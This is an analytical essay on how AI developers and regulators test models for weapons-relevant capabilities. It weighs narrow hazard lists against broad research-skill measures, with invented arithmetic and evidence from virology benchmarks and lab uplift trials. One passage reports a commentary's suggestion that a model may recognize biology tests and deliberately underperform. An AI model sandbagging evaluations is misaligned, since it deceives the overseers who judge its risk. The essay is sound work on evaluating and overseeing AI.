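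In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and they include new weapons of mass destruction among the resulting challenges. Their forecast does not depend on AI improving itself. According to a summary of the paper, even if developers stopped adding computing power and improved their algorithms more slowly, MacAskill and Moorhouse would still expect something like a century of progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers.

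If the forecast of a century of invention per decade is right, lists of hazardous fields will go out of date faster. A committee that reviewed its list once a year would face ten years' worth of change at each meeting, unless it also used AI to speed up its work. A measure of general research capability needs no such review, because it doesn't name any fields. The forecast is uncertain, since factories and physical experiments may not speed up as much as thinking does. It also covers only the pace of invention, not which fields new weapons would come from.

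*AI and Cheap Weapons* comes closest to naming new weapons, though it describes them as "necessarily speculative". Its best evidence is about known weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money in the 1990s but failed to make working biological weapons, largely because it lacked expertise that an AI model might now supply. The table sorts four of the essay's new weapons by whether tests in virology, toxicology and the chemistry of explosives would give any warning.

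| Speculative weapon | Science it would need | Would the narrow tests give warning? |
|---|---|---|
| A new chemical agent unknown to regulators | Chemistry, toxicology | Probably |
| Mirror bacteria | Synthetic biology, chemistry | Perhaps, but tests about viruses could miss it |
| Insect-sized drones that carry poison | Robotics, materials science, toxicology | Only about the poison |
| An antimatter bomb | Particle physics | No |

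The evidence that anyone could build these weapons varies widely. For the drones, the essay points out that bumblebees can fly and steer themselves, which shows that physics allows such a machine but not that an engineer with a good AI model could build one cheaply. The antimatter bomb would require a way of making and storing antimatter that nobody has.

Each of the four examples describes a weapon whose field could be added to the list. Supporters of a broad measure most fear a weapon that nobody has imagined yet, and they can't give an example of one, because anyone who can describe a weapon can also add its field. The table does show that a short list can miss weapons people have already imagined, but a longer list would fix that part of the problem.

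### Does research skill lead to new weapons?

OpenAI has begun to test for something like the ability these writers worry about. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes *EUREKA-Bench*, an exploratory test in which a model has to develop new methods for making predictions in computational biology, such as how stable a protein is. OpenAI grades the method's accuracy and novelty separately. Its stated reason is that scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are "hard to anticipate". The same reasoning supports a broad measure, although OpenAI applies it only within biology.

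The same system card contains evidence against inferring weapons ability from research skill. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards removed, would come up with new biological threats. Turner quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. OpenAI rated the same model High for AI self-improvement, a level it defines as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A broad alarm based on that skill would have been a false alarm about novel biological threats, at least by the experts' judgment.

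Only two experts took part, and they used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialized knowledge. A skilled biologist might have got much more out of the model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, also raises the possibility that the model recognizes biology tests and deliberately underperforms on them. Still, this is one of the few direct comparisons of general research ability with the ability to invent a threat, and the two did not match.

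### An alarm that always sounds

Few authors, if any, defend using a broad measure on its own. The National Academies panel accepted that setting priorities requires lists. Bostrom writes about policing and governance, and MacAskill and Moorhouse about preparing for many challenges at once. *AI and Cheap Weapons* calls for governments to screen and control the release of leading models now, but it organizes its account of near-term dangers around biology, chemistry and hacking. OpenAI uses its creativity test alongside more specific ones. Critics and supporters mostly have to construct the strongest case for a broad measure alone from these sources.

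There is a good reason for this reluctance, and the formula above shows it, because the formula applies whether or not a measure raises an alarm. If a broad measure raises an alarm for every leading model, dangerous or not, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The alarm then doesn't help a developer decide whether to block questions, delay a release or call in outside experts.

Supporters of a broad measure can answer that narrow alarms also become less useful as more models trigger them. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity level in September 2026. By late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) had reported that a model with a tenth of Astra's price per token had also reached it. Both versions of GPT-6.2 reached it in November. A narrow alarm stays useful for longer than a broad one because it shows which skill to guard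 against, but it may soon stop distinguishing one leading model from another.

Supporters of a broad measure can also point to precautions that do not depend on knowing the weapon. The clearest example is securing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, whether to make a known virus or something nobody has imagined. A filter has to recognize dangerous questions, so nobody can design one for an unimagined weapon. Better security also disrupts honest users less than filtering does. A biologist whose questions are blocked may lose an afternoon of work, but she would probably never notice tighter security on the developer's servers.

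Both companies already have rules of this kind. When a model reaches High for self-improvement, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, OpenAI's framework requires stricter security controls but no additional filtering of users' questions. Anthropic recommends stronger security for models that reach its threshold for automated research, which it tests only through AI research. Developers of these models should protect the weights to roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research organization, and be able to stop malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic presents this as a goal for the whole industry and does not promise to reach it alone.

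This answer defends the broad alarm, but it leaves little need for the measurement. If every leading model needs secure weights, a government could require them without testing any model's research ability. The measure would still help to decide when the requirement should begin and how far below the leading models it should extend. *TasteVal* could have been informative when a model first matched human experts, even though it would have flagged nearly every leading model afterwards.

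Securing the weights also does not stop a customer from misusing a model through the developer's own website. Companies that publish their weights, such as the makers of Kimi K3, could not adopt the precaution without giving up the way they distribute their models, and the biologists who turned to open models after a refusal would lose their alternative.

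## The case for a narrow core with a check for everything else

Several developers and the European Union already combine narrow and broad measures. They test the listed fields thoroughly and use a less demanding procedure, called a residual check, to catch dangers outside those fields. A residual check might be a set of general benchmarks, a panel of experts or a search through customers' requests. They hope to get precise warnings where specialists know what to look for, and at least some chance of noticing other dangers. Whether this works depends mostly on what a developer does when the broad measure indicates a danger and the narrow one doesn't.

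### When the two alarms disagree

A developer with two alarms needs a rule for combining them. If it acts only when both fire, it gets fewer false alarms, because a harmless model has to set off two alarms instead of one. But a dangerous model escapes by getting past either of them. If the developer acts when either alarm fires, it catches more real threats and puts up with the false alarms of both. In symbols, with $s$ for sensitivity, $f$ for the share of harmless models that set off an alarm, and $B$ and $N$ for broad and narrow:

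$$s_{\text{both}} \le \min(s_B, s_N), \qquad f_{\text{either}} \ge \max(f_B, f_N)$$

The broad alarm fires for nearly all leading models. For those models, requiring both alarms gives the same answer as the narrow measure alone, and accepting either gives the same answer as the broad measure alone, so neither rule improves on a single measure. The broad alarm adds something only if it triggers a different and cheaper response, as in the last column.

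| Broad alarm | Narrow alarm | If both must fire | If either is enough | Graded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Silent | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Fires | Silent | Nothing | Full safeguards | Residual check |
| Silent | Fires | Nothing | Full safeguards | Full safeguards in that field |
| Fires | Fires | Full safeguards | Full safeguards | Full safeguards in that field, residual check elsewhere |

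A model that could help invent a weapon from an unlisted field would probably set off only the broad alarm, while a model that knows genetic sequences and little else could set off only the narrow one. When both alarms go off, as they usually do for leading models because these already set off alarms in biology, the developer still needs the residual check, since a filter on virology questions does nothing about a weapon that comes from robotics. The rarer the real threats are, the fewer resources the check should use.

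### General ability as a gate

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models trail the leading ones. It spares them expensive weapons tests until there is some reason to run them:

1. The developer runs ordinary benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. It fills in its own threshold for each, somewhat below the best models of early 2024.
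2. It runs cheap tests in the fields of concern, again with thresholds of its own. One example is a multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols, on which human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57%.
3. It checks whether it has specially trained the model on chemical or biological data.
4. If the model reaches any threshold, or has had the special training, the developer runs the full hazard tests. For chemical and biological weapons, these could include an uplift trial with non-experts on safe stand-in tasks.
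5. If the developer cannot rule out a hazardous ability, it adds the matching safeguards or halts development until it can.

Any one result is enough to open the gate, so the template lets through few models that deserve a closer look. A false alarm at this stage is also fairly cheap, since it leads to more tests and not directly to blocked questions. (It isn't free. A developer that cannot confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate has to stop frontier development.)

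The gap is in the fourth step. The full tests cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and developers may add other areas if they choose. If a model triggers these tests because it is very good at mechanical engineering, the developer will carefully test its chemistry, biology, hacking and AI research, but may learn nothing about what it could do with mechanical engineering.

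Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Nearly any new model from a serious developer would now beat the early 2024 scores, so those thresholds would be triggered almost every time. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) avoids this by using only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. Microsoft tests six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, and repeats the tests at least every six months. Models that show frontier ability get a deeper assessment, which again covers only listed dangers.

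Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early indicator, but it intends to replace them with more direct tests of the listed dangers as those tests mature. That would make the gate more accurate for known dangers, but it would also remove the part of routine testing most likely to detect an unexpected capability, and leave unforeseen risks to Microsoft's separate research.

### The blind spot in Google's rule

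General ability has a smaller role in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of which appeared in April. Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, it normally runs a full assessment, whatever the general benchmarks show. The benchmarks matter for later versions of the same model. Google repeats the full assessment for a later version only if both of these conditions hold:

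- The version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
- Google believes that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

General benchmarks and facts such as the model's size help determine whether the first condition is met. To check the second, Google may run quick versions of its tests in the listed domains. Requiring both conditions avoids a lot of retesting, but a dangerous improvement can go unexamined if it fails even one of them.

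The full assessment covers four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research together with misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developers' intentions. Google has defined worrying levels of capability in each. If a model reaches none of these levels, Google considers its risk acceptable for further development and release, reasoning that it should lack the ability to contribute substantially to severe harm.

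This reasoning is sound for the kinds of harm that Google has written scenarios for, but it applies much less to other kinds. An updated model might become brilliant at robotics and materials science, and be able to help someone build swarms of cheap, insect-sized drones. Its general scores would jump, which meets the first condition. But the quick tests in biology, hacking and the other listed domains would show little change, so Google could reasonably conclude that its earlier reasons still stand and skip the full assessment. Running it would probably not have helped, because none of the listed levels is about drones. Google would have evidence of a large change in the model, but no rule requiring anyone to find out what the change could be used for.

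Google DeepMind writes that it continues to assess whether severe risks may arise in other domains, and that it will update its approach "as appropriate". It adds that its other safety practices cover risks outside the framework. But this assessment is part of Google's wider research, not a step that each model has to pass. If Google took a year to identify drones as a danger, it could release several capable models in the meantime and correctly report that all of them had met its rule.

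### Known dangers without a good test

A well-known danger can also go untested. OpenAI's second list, Research Categories, covers abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet its five criteria. Of the five categories in the 2025 framework, nuclear and radiological risk is the only one about weapons. The other four concern a model's own behavior, such as deliberately underperforming on safety tests or copying itself to other computers.

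OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological risk more closely until 2025, when it moved this risk to the second list. It cited the problem of classified information and argued that anyone building a nuclear weapon would face large physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material. For each Research Category, OpenAI has committed to working out in more detail how the harm could happen, developing better tests, and publishing summaries where feasible. Its internal Safety Advisory Group receives the results and decides whether the evidence justifies recommending a policy change. For nuclear risk, OpenAI could respond by strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government.

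This seems a reasonable place for nuclear weapons. It keeps some people working on the problem without raising an alarm over every model that is good at physics. But as a residual check, it covers only dangers that somebody has already named.

Nothing forces a category off the list, either. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published the following year, OpenAI explains its position on nuclear weapons in almost the same words as in 2025, and still plans to develop threat models and talk to national security officials. It may have made progress that it cannot publish, but outsiders cannot tell whether the research is moving slowly or not at all.

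### A duty to keep looking

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits developers who sign it to search for other dangers. Signing can help them show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but it is optional, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), because a developer may show compliance in other ways. The European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

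The Code's safety chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. It specifies four risks that developers must always assess, the same four that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Developers must also look for others:

1. They compile a list of risks that the model could pose, starting from five very general types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They have to consider outside research, past incidents, experience with similar models and relevant information from the EU's AI Office.
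2. They analyze each risk, for instance how fast the harm could happen and whether anyone could reverse it.
3. They decide which of these risks are systemic, write scenarios for them and assess them alongside the four specified ones.

A weapon not yet invented would clearly fit under "public security". The Code also lists capabilities that developers should treat as possible sources of risk, and after the four familiar kinds of weapon it adds "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". As written, this is the widest check for everything else among the designs described here.

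The Code is less demanding about how a developer handles any extra risk it finds. For the four specified risks, the developer must define measurable levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if levels are unsuitable. Some flexibility is unavoidable, since nobody can write a precise threshold for a weapon they have only just thought of.

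The Code requires open-ended testing, which is meant to reveal unexpected behavior and abilities, but only as part of analyzing a risk that the developer has already identified. A developer could probably comply by running these tests within biology and hacking, without ever asking the model about drones.

OpenAI's framework describes a "holistic" assessment that draws on the company's own research and, where appropriate, on academics, independent experts and governments. OpenAI names no risks outside the Code's four that it considered and rejected, so readers cannot tell how thoroughly it searched for others. The AI Office should be able to tell, because the Code requires developers to describe the search in a report to the Office before they release a model.

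OpenAI is also cautious about the lighter tests that the Code expects throughout a model's life, writing that it "may from time to time" run them to decide whether it needs more safeguards or an updated report. Under the Code, a worrying result can lead the developer to widen the assessment as well as deepen it, but OpenAI does not mention using the tests to decide whether to look at more fields.

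### What a cheaper response could look like

None of these designs includes a clear instruction for handling a model that excels at science in general but raises no alarm in the listed fields, though they contain most of what a developer would need to write such an instruction.

The most direct response is an open-ended expert review. The developer gives scientists from unlisted fields a version of the model without its safeguards and asks them to find the most harmful thing they could do with its help. The scientists can follow hunches, which an exam doesn't allow. Microsoft already uses open-ended red teaming, in which people probe a model without a fixed set of questions, to look for new risks.

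The Code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Ten scientists working that long would contribute 200 days, about a year's work for one person, which is a small expense for a company that trains leading models. Choosing the ten brings back the problem of the list, but the developer could draw some of their fields at random and change them for each model. A roboticist might overlook a military use that a weapons specialist would spot at once, so it would make sense to pair the scientists with weapons specialists.

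A developer that monitors how people use its model doesn't have to imagine the weapon itself, only notice when a user is working on one. The Code's examples of monitoring include setting up anonymous reporting channels, watching public forums and analyzing logs in ways that protect users' privacy. But automated monitors tend to flag familiar signs. One built to flag questions about pathogens would miss an odd series of questions about tiny motors, so someone would have to look for unusual patterns as well as forbidden subjects.

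Monitoring also can't start until people are using the model, and it is much harder for open-weight models. Microsoft's phased releases would help with the late start. If a model shows novel abilities, Microsoft may first share it with a group of trusted users and study how they use it before a general launch.

A third option is to test more fields, with less effort on each. A developer could run automated exams in thirty sciences, with no weapons content, and compare the results with those of its previous model. If scores jumped in one science, experts would examine the new model's abilities in that science. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar method already used in biology, where developers check whether a new model scores consistently lower than one they previously judged safe enough to release.

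This comparison is less informative outside the listed fields. The developer judged the earlier model safe by testing it in virology and hacking, so a new model that is no better at robotics has not been shown to be safe in that field, though the comparison would at least reveal a change. Low scores are more useful when they cover everything, including general research, because a model that is no better than an older one at anything is unlikely to be the first that could help invent a new weapon. The Code relies on the same idea when it lets developers skip outside evaluations for models that score no higher than a safe reference model on both general and risk-specific benchmarks, provided nothing else suggests a greater risk.

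None of these responses would normally block a biologist's question or delay a launch for long, so it is tolerable for the broad alarm to fire for every leading model.

### How a check becomes a formality

Critics can object that a model has no obvious way to fail a residual check. A virology test produces a score, and everyone involved knows beforehand which score would bring stronger safeguards. But if three experts spend two days with the model in an open-ended review and write a memo reporting that they found nothing alarming, nobody can say whether the model passed. When time runs short before a launch, a review that has never stopped one is easy to cut.

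The published policies give this worry some support. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they assessed scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The companies mainly described predefined categories and set out no process for detecting new threats. They also qualified important decisions with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, who might notice that a check had become a formality.

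Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, so some companies may do more than they promise. Their assessment also predates the 2026 versions of Google's and Microsoft's policies. But Google's commitment to look for new domains still includes the words "as appropriate", and the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that the new version is better overall but still relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

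A developer could make the check harder to weaken by fixing its budget in advance, such as ten scientists for 20 days with every major model. It could also decide beforehand what kind of finding would count. Reviewers can't score a danger that nobody has defined, but they might be able to judge it. For example, if two reviewers independently described a believable path from the model's help to thousands of deaths, the developer would put that field on a provisional list and build at least a rough test for it before training the next model. This rule keeps OpenAI's requirements that a risk be plausible and severe, but drops the requirement that the risk be measurable.

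Imaginative reviewers might meet that standard often. This would lead to a few unnecessary tests, which would do much less harm than wrongly restricting drug research. A bigger problem is that the developer would still be judging its own search. The Code partly addresses this, because the AI Office receives a description of the search and the company's management has to oversee "appropriate" resources for managing risk, though the Code does not say how much is appropriate. Still, an official who had read a dozen of these descriptions could probably tell if a company had put little effort into its search.

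## How many false alarms narrowing removes, and what it costs in missed threats

A developer that switches from a broad measure to a narrow one will probably get fewer false alarms but miss more threats. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how good or bad that tradeoff is, but nobody has the necessary figures for AI models, so every number in the example below is invented. A developer can't use the example to choose a measure, but it shows which of the unknown numbers matter most.

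### Two hundred imaginary models

Suppose assessors test 200 models, of which four are real threats and 196 are harmless. Three of the four threats would help someone make a weapon through listed fields such as virology, and one through an unlisted field.

The broad measure flags all four threats and half of the harmless models. That makes 4 + 98 = 102 alarms, of which 3.9% are real.

The narrow measure fires for 90% of the threats from listed fields and for 10% of all other models. The 10% also applies to the threat from the unlisted field, on the assumption that a virology exam is no better at flagging a brilliant robot designer than at flagging a harmless model. The average number of alarms is

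$$(0.9 \times 3) + (0.1 \times 1) + (0.1 \times 196) = 2.7 + 0.1 + 19.6 = 22.4$$

The 19.6 are false alarms and the other 2.8 are real. (Nobody can catch 2.8 models. It is the average that assessors would get if they repeated the exercise many times.)

| Invented example | Broad measure | Narrow measure |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 102 | 22.4 |
| False alarms | 98 | 19.6 |
| Threats caught, out of 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
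| Precision | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 70% |

Narrowing removes four-fifths of the false alarms and makes each alarm about three times as likely to be real. But seven out of eight alarms are still false, because harmless models outnumber threats by 49 to 1.

To judge the trade, the developer has to decide how much worse a missed threat is than a false alarm. Let $M$ be the cost of a missed threat and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. Narrowing saves 78.4 false alarms and adds 1.2 missed threats, so it pays only if

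$$1.2\,M < 78.4\,F, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{M}{F} < 65.3$$

With these numbers, a developer should keep the broad measure if they think missing one dangerous model is worse than needlessly restricting about 65 harmless ones.

### What a missed threat costs

$M$ is the harm from missing a model that could help with a weapon, and the model does that harm only if somebody uses it for an attack. $M$ could therefore be smaller than the harm from 65 delayed product launches, even though a weapon that killed thousands of people would surely be worse than those delays. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that biological attacks are extremely rare, although the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine every year. The deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

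Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a false alarm costs $20 million in lost sales and delayed research, and that a successful attack would do $200 billion of damage. Then 65.3 false alarms cost about $1.3 billion, or 0.65% of the attack's damage. Narrowing is worthwhile if a missed model has less than about a 1 in 150 chance of leading to such an attack. Reasonable people could estimate that chance as well above or below 1 in 150.

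The calculation also assumes that the ninety-eighth false alarm is no worse than the first. In practice, developers might start to ignore a measure that was nearly always wrong, and the broad measure's extra false alarms are worth accepting only if people keep responding to it. If developers ignored 30% of the broad alarms at random, they would act on only 2.8 of the four real threats on average, the same number as with the narrow measure, and would still respond to 68.6 false alarms.

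### The share of threats from unlisted fields

The result depends heavily on the assumption that one threat in four comes from an unlisted field. The table shows the results if none do and if two in four do. Narrowing removes 78.4 false alarms in every row.

| Threats from unlisted fields (invented) | Narrow alarms, on average | Threats the narrow measure misses | Narrowing pays if a miss costs less than |
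|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 23.2 | 0.4 | 196 false alarms |
| 1 of 4 | 22.4 | 1.2 | 65 false alarms |
| 2 of 4 | 21.6 | 2.0 | 39 false alarms |

Someone who believes that every serious threat will come through virology, toxicology or explosives can therefore prefer the narrow measure as long as they consider a missed threat no worse than 196 false alarms. The limit drops to 39 for someone who expects half the threats to come from elsewhere. These two people could choose different measures even if they agreed about everything else, including how terrible a weapon would be.

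The general formula makes it easier to try other numbers. With $H$ harmless models, $T$ threats and a share $q$ of the threats in unlisted fields,

$$\frac{M}{F} < \frac{H}{T} \times \frac{f_B - f_N}{s_B - (1-q)\,s_L - q f_N}$$

Here $f_B$ and $f_N$ are the shares of harmless models that the broad and narrow measures flag, $s_B$ is the sensitivity of the broad measure, and $s_L$ is the sensitivity of the narrow measure to threats from listed fields. With the example's numbers, the right-hand side is $49 \times 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.8q)$.

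A developer can't learn $q$ by testing models in the listed fields. The number of narrow alarms barely changes from one row of the table to the next, and chance alone would move it up or down by about four. Investigating every alarm wouldn't help much either, because an assessor would learn how many of the flagged models were dangerous but not how many dangerous models had passed. If she found three real threats among the alarms, she could have missed none or ten.

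Any estimate of $q$ has to come from outside the tests, for instance from the history of weapons or a closer look at models that passed. A developer that adopts a narrow measure without such an estimate is assuming that $q$ is small.

### What a cheap review adds

If a model sets off only the broad alarm, the developer could have experts review it quickly instead of applying full safeguards.

Assume, for simplicity, that every model that sets off the narrow alarm also sets off the broad one. Then 102 − 22.4 = 79.6 models set off only the broad alarm, and on average 1.2 of them are threats. Suppose that a review costs a tenth as much as a false alarm and finds half of those threats:

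$$\frac{79.6 \times 0.1}{1.2 \times 0.5} = \frac{7.96}{0.6} \approx 13$$

With the reviews, the developer catches 3.4 of the four threats on average, compared with 2.8 from the narrow measure alone. For each extra threat caught, the reviews impose a burden equal to about 13 false alarms. Giving all 79.6 models full safeguards instead would raise that burden to about 65.

The review is more worthwhile if many threats come from unlisted fields. If two of the four threats do, the review raises about 8 false alarms for each extra threat it catches. If none do, it raises about 39, because the reviewers are then searching nearly 80 models for the few threats that the virology and toxicology exams missed.

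The weakest assumption is that reviewers would find half the threats, since nobody has measured how good such reviews are. If they found only a tenth, there would be about 66 false alarms for each extra threat caught, and the developer might as well treat every broad alarm as real, which gives 65. Reviewers could also raise false alarms of their own. If they wrongly flagged one harmless model in twenty, the number of false alarms per extra threat caught would rise from 13 to about 20, still much less than 65.

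### A virology test that leading models easily beat

The example assumes that a narrow measure flags only one harmless model in ten, but real tests in hazardous fields may flag a much larger share.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a widely used narrow measure. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people involved in the project, 57 virologists helped write its 322 multiple-choice questions. Many include images, and many describe niche problems from the virologists' own experiments. The questions are meant to be hard to answer with a search engine. SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the test, gave about three dozen leading experts questions from their own specialties. The experts scored only about 22% on average.

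AI models passed that level quickly. AI Frontiers reports that GPT-4o, released in 2024, did better than 53% of the experts. A year later, o3 did better than nearly all of them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that by May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. SecureBio has since tested an unreleased model that beat every earlier score.

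A threshold set at the level of a typical expert would therefore have raised an alarm for almost every leading model of the past two years. Other tests became uninformative even sooner. Epoch AI found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk, though not, at the time, on the VCT.

The developer could raise the threshold to, say, 50%, but then most of the human experts would count as harmless. AI Frontiers makes this objection to some company thresholds, which are now so high that a virologist with the skills to cause serious harm might fall below them.

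If the narrow measure in the example flagged 40% of the other models instead of 10%, narrowing would remove only 19.6 false alarms. It would then be worthwhile only if a missed threat were less bad than about 22 false alarms, rather than 65.

A narrow test can also miss a threat because a model refuses to answer the questions. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused to answer between 35% and 90% of the questions in two related biology tests, although they did very well on the questions they answered. An assessor who counted refusals as wrong answers would greatly underestimate these models' knowledge.

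None of this shows that the alarms are false. A model that beats virologists at virology questions might be dangerous. Testing this requires a laboratory study of whether people get further with the model than without it.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked in up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble building a harmless virus from its genetic sequence.

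Half of the participants could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous questions switched off. The organizers gave each participant a goal and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. Participants had to work out which materials to request from a list that included useless ones.

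The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models did seem to help with some of the work. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

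In an analysis they added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated an uplift of 1.4, where 1 means no help. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made people slightly worse at the tasks or more than twice as good, but probably didn't make them five times as good.

These results were a surprise. Before the trial, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. A co-author writing for METR (2026) reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing them.

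A larger effect might not have raised those estimates much either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters were asked what it would mean if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, and they associated it with only a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Presumably they thought laboratory skill was just one of several obstacles.

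### Was the virology alarm false?

One of the available models was o3, which had outscored nearly all the virologists on the VCT. Yet people who could use it were no more likely to complete the core tasks than people who could not. A VCT alarm for o3 therefore looks false as a warning about what novices could do in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. Participants could also use Claude Opus 4, so the precautions Anthropic took with that model may have been unnecessary for the same reason.

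The trial was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were much lower. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

Another trial from the same period found a large benefit, but it tested people at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices took several biology tests, including the VCT. They scored 5.1% on the VCT with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, which is above the human experts' average. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

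Hong and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap. Virologists wrote the VCT in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models heavily did no better at growing cells than people who used them little, and 40% of the group with AI never uploaded a picture of their work.

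### Bad advice as well as inexperience

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), a team from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the trial participants' chats and notebooks. They were testing a popular interpretation of the trial, that laboratory work requires hands-on skill which no chatbot can supply. If that were right, novices would remain fairly harmless however good the models became.

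The DNA task began with a puzzle that required no laboratory skill. Participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and choose a suitable method for joining them. In the original analysis, 56 of the people with AI requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them went on to assemble the DNA correctly. Nearly four in five therefore appeared to have failed for lack of hands-on skill.

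But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a workable method in their final attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate the original figures implied. The models had often given bad advice on a problem they could in principle have solved from the text alone.

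The 41% is an upper estimate, because people who solved the puzzle may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and the others might have failed there even with good advice. Still, the finding makes the trial less reassuring about newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills, so it is risky to rely on attackers' inexperience. SecureBio has an interest here, since its own virology test looks more useful if hands-on skill matters less. But the notebook evidence is fairly concrete, and that interest is no reason to reject it.

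Newer models still have trouble with some practical decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real cases in drug discovery and genomics research where a laboratory had to choose its next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The criteria were based on what the laboratory actually decided, though another choice might sometimes have been just as good. One-sentence hints also showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they weren't using, so a user who knew what to hint at might have got better answers.

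The next step is to repeat the trial with current models. Active Site planned a follow-up for later in 2026, according to Hindustan Times, but does not appear to have published any results. The small planning trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* is a poor substitute. Beam had one of the highest VCT scores, and the trial found no material uplift, but only in comparison with Kimi K3.

Time is a bigger obstacle to running trials than money. METR puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for creating the VCT, and adding another model to a trial costs little. But four people worked on Active Site's trial for over a year, and developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it. The co-author therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year to check what scores on quicker tests mean. Developers could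 then estimate how often narrow alarms are false, but the trials would not cover unlisted fields.

### Why the result doesn't settle the matter for experts

Active Site tested whether AI could turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. A trained biologist needs a different kind of help because she already knows how to keep cells alive, can often tell when a model's advice is wrong, and can ask a precise question about the step that failed. The bad advice that misled many novices might delay her by ten minutes. Hong and colleagues make a similar point and warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

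There is some evidence about experts, but it comes mostly from written plans. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic found that people with PhDs who used its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than people with only the internet. Every protocol still contained at least one error that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas, which suggests that expertise only partly protects people from bad advice.

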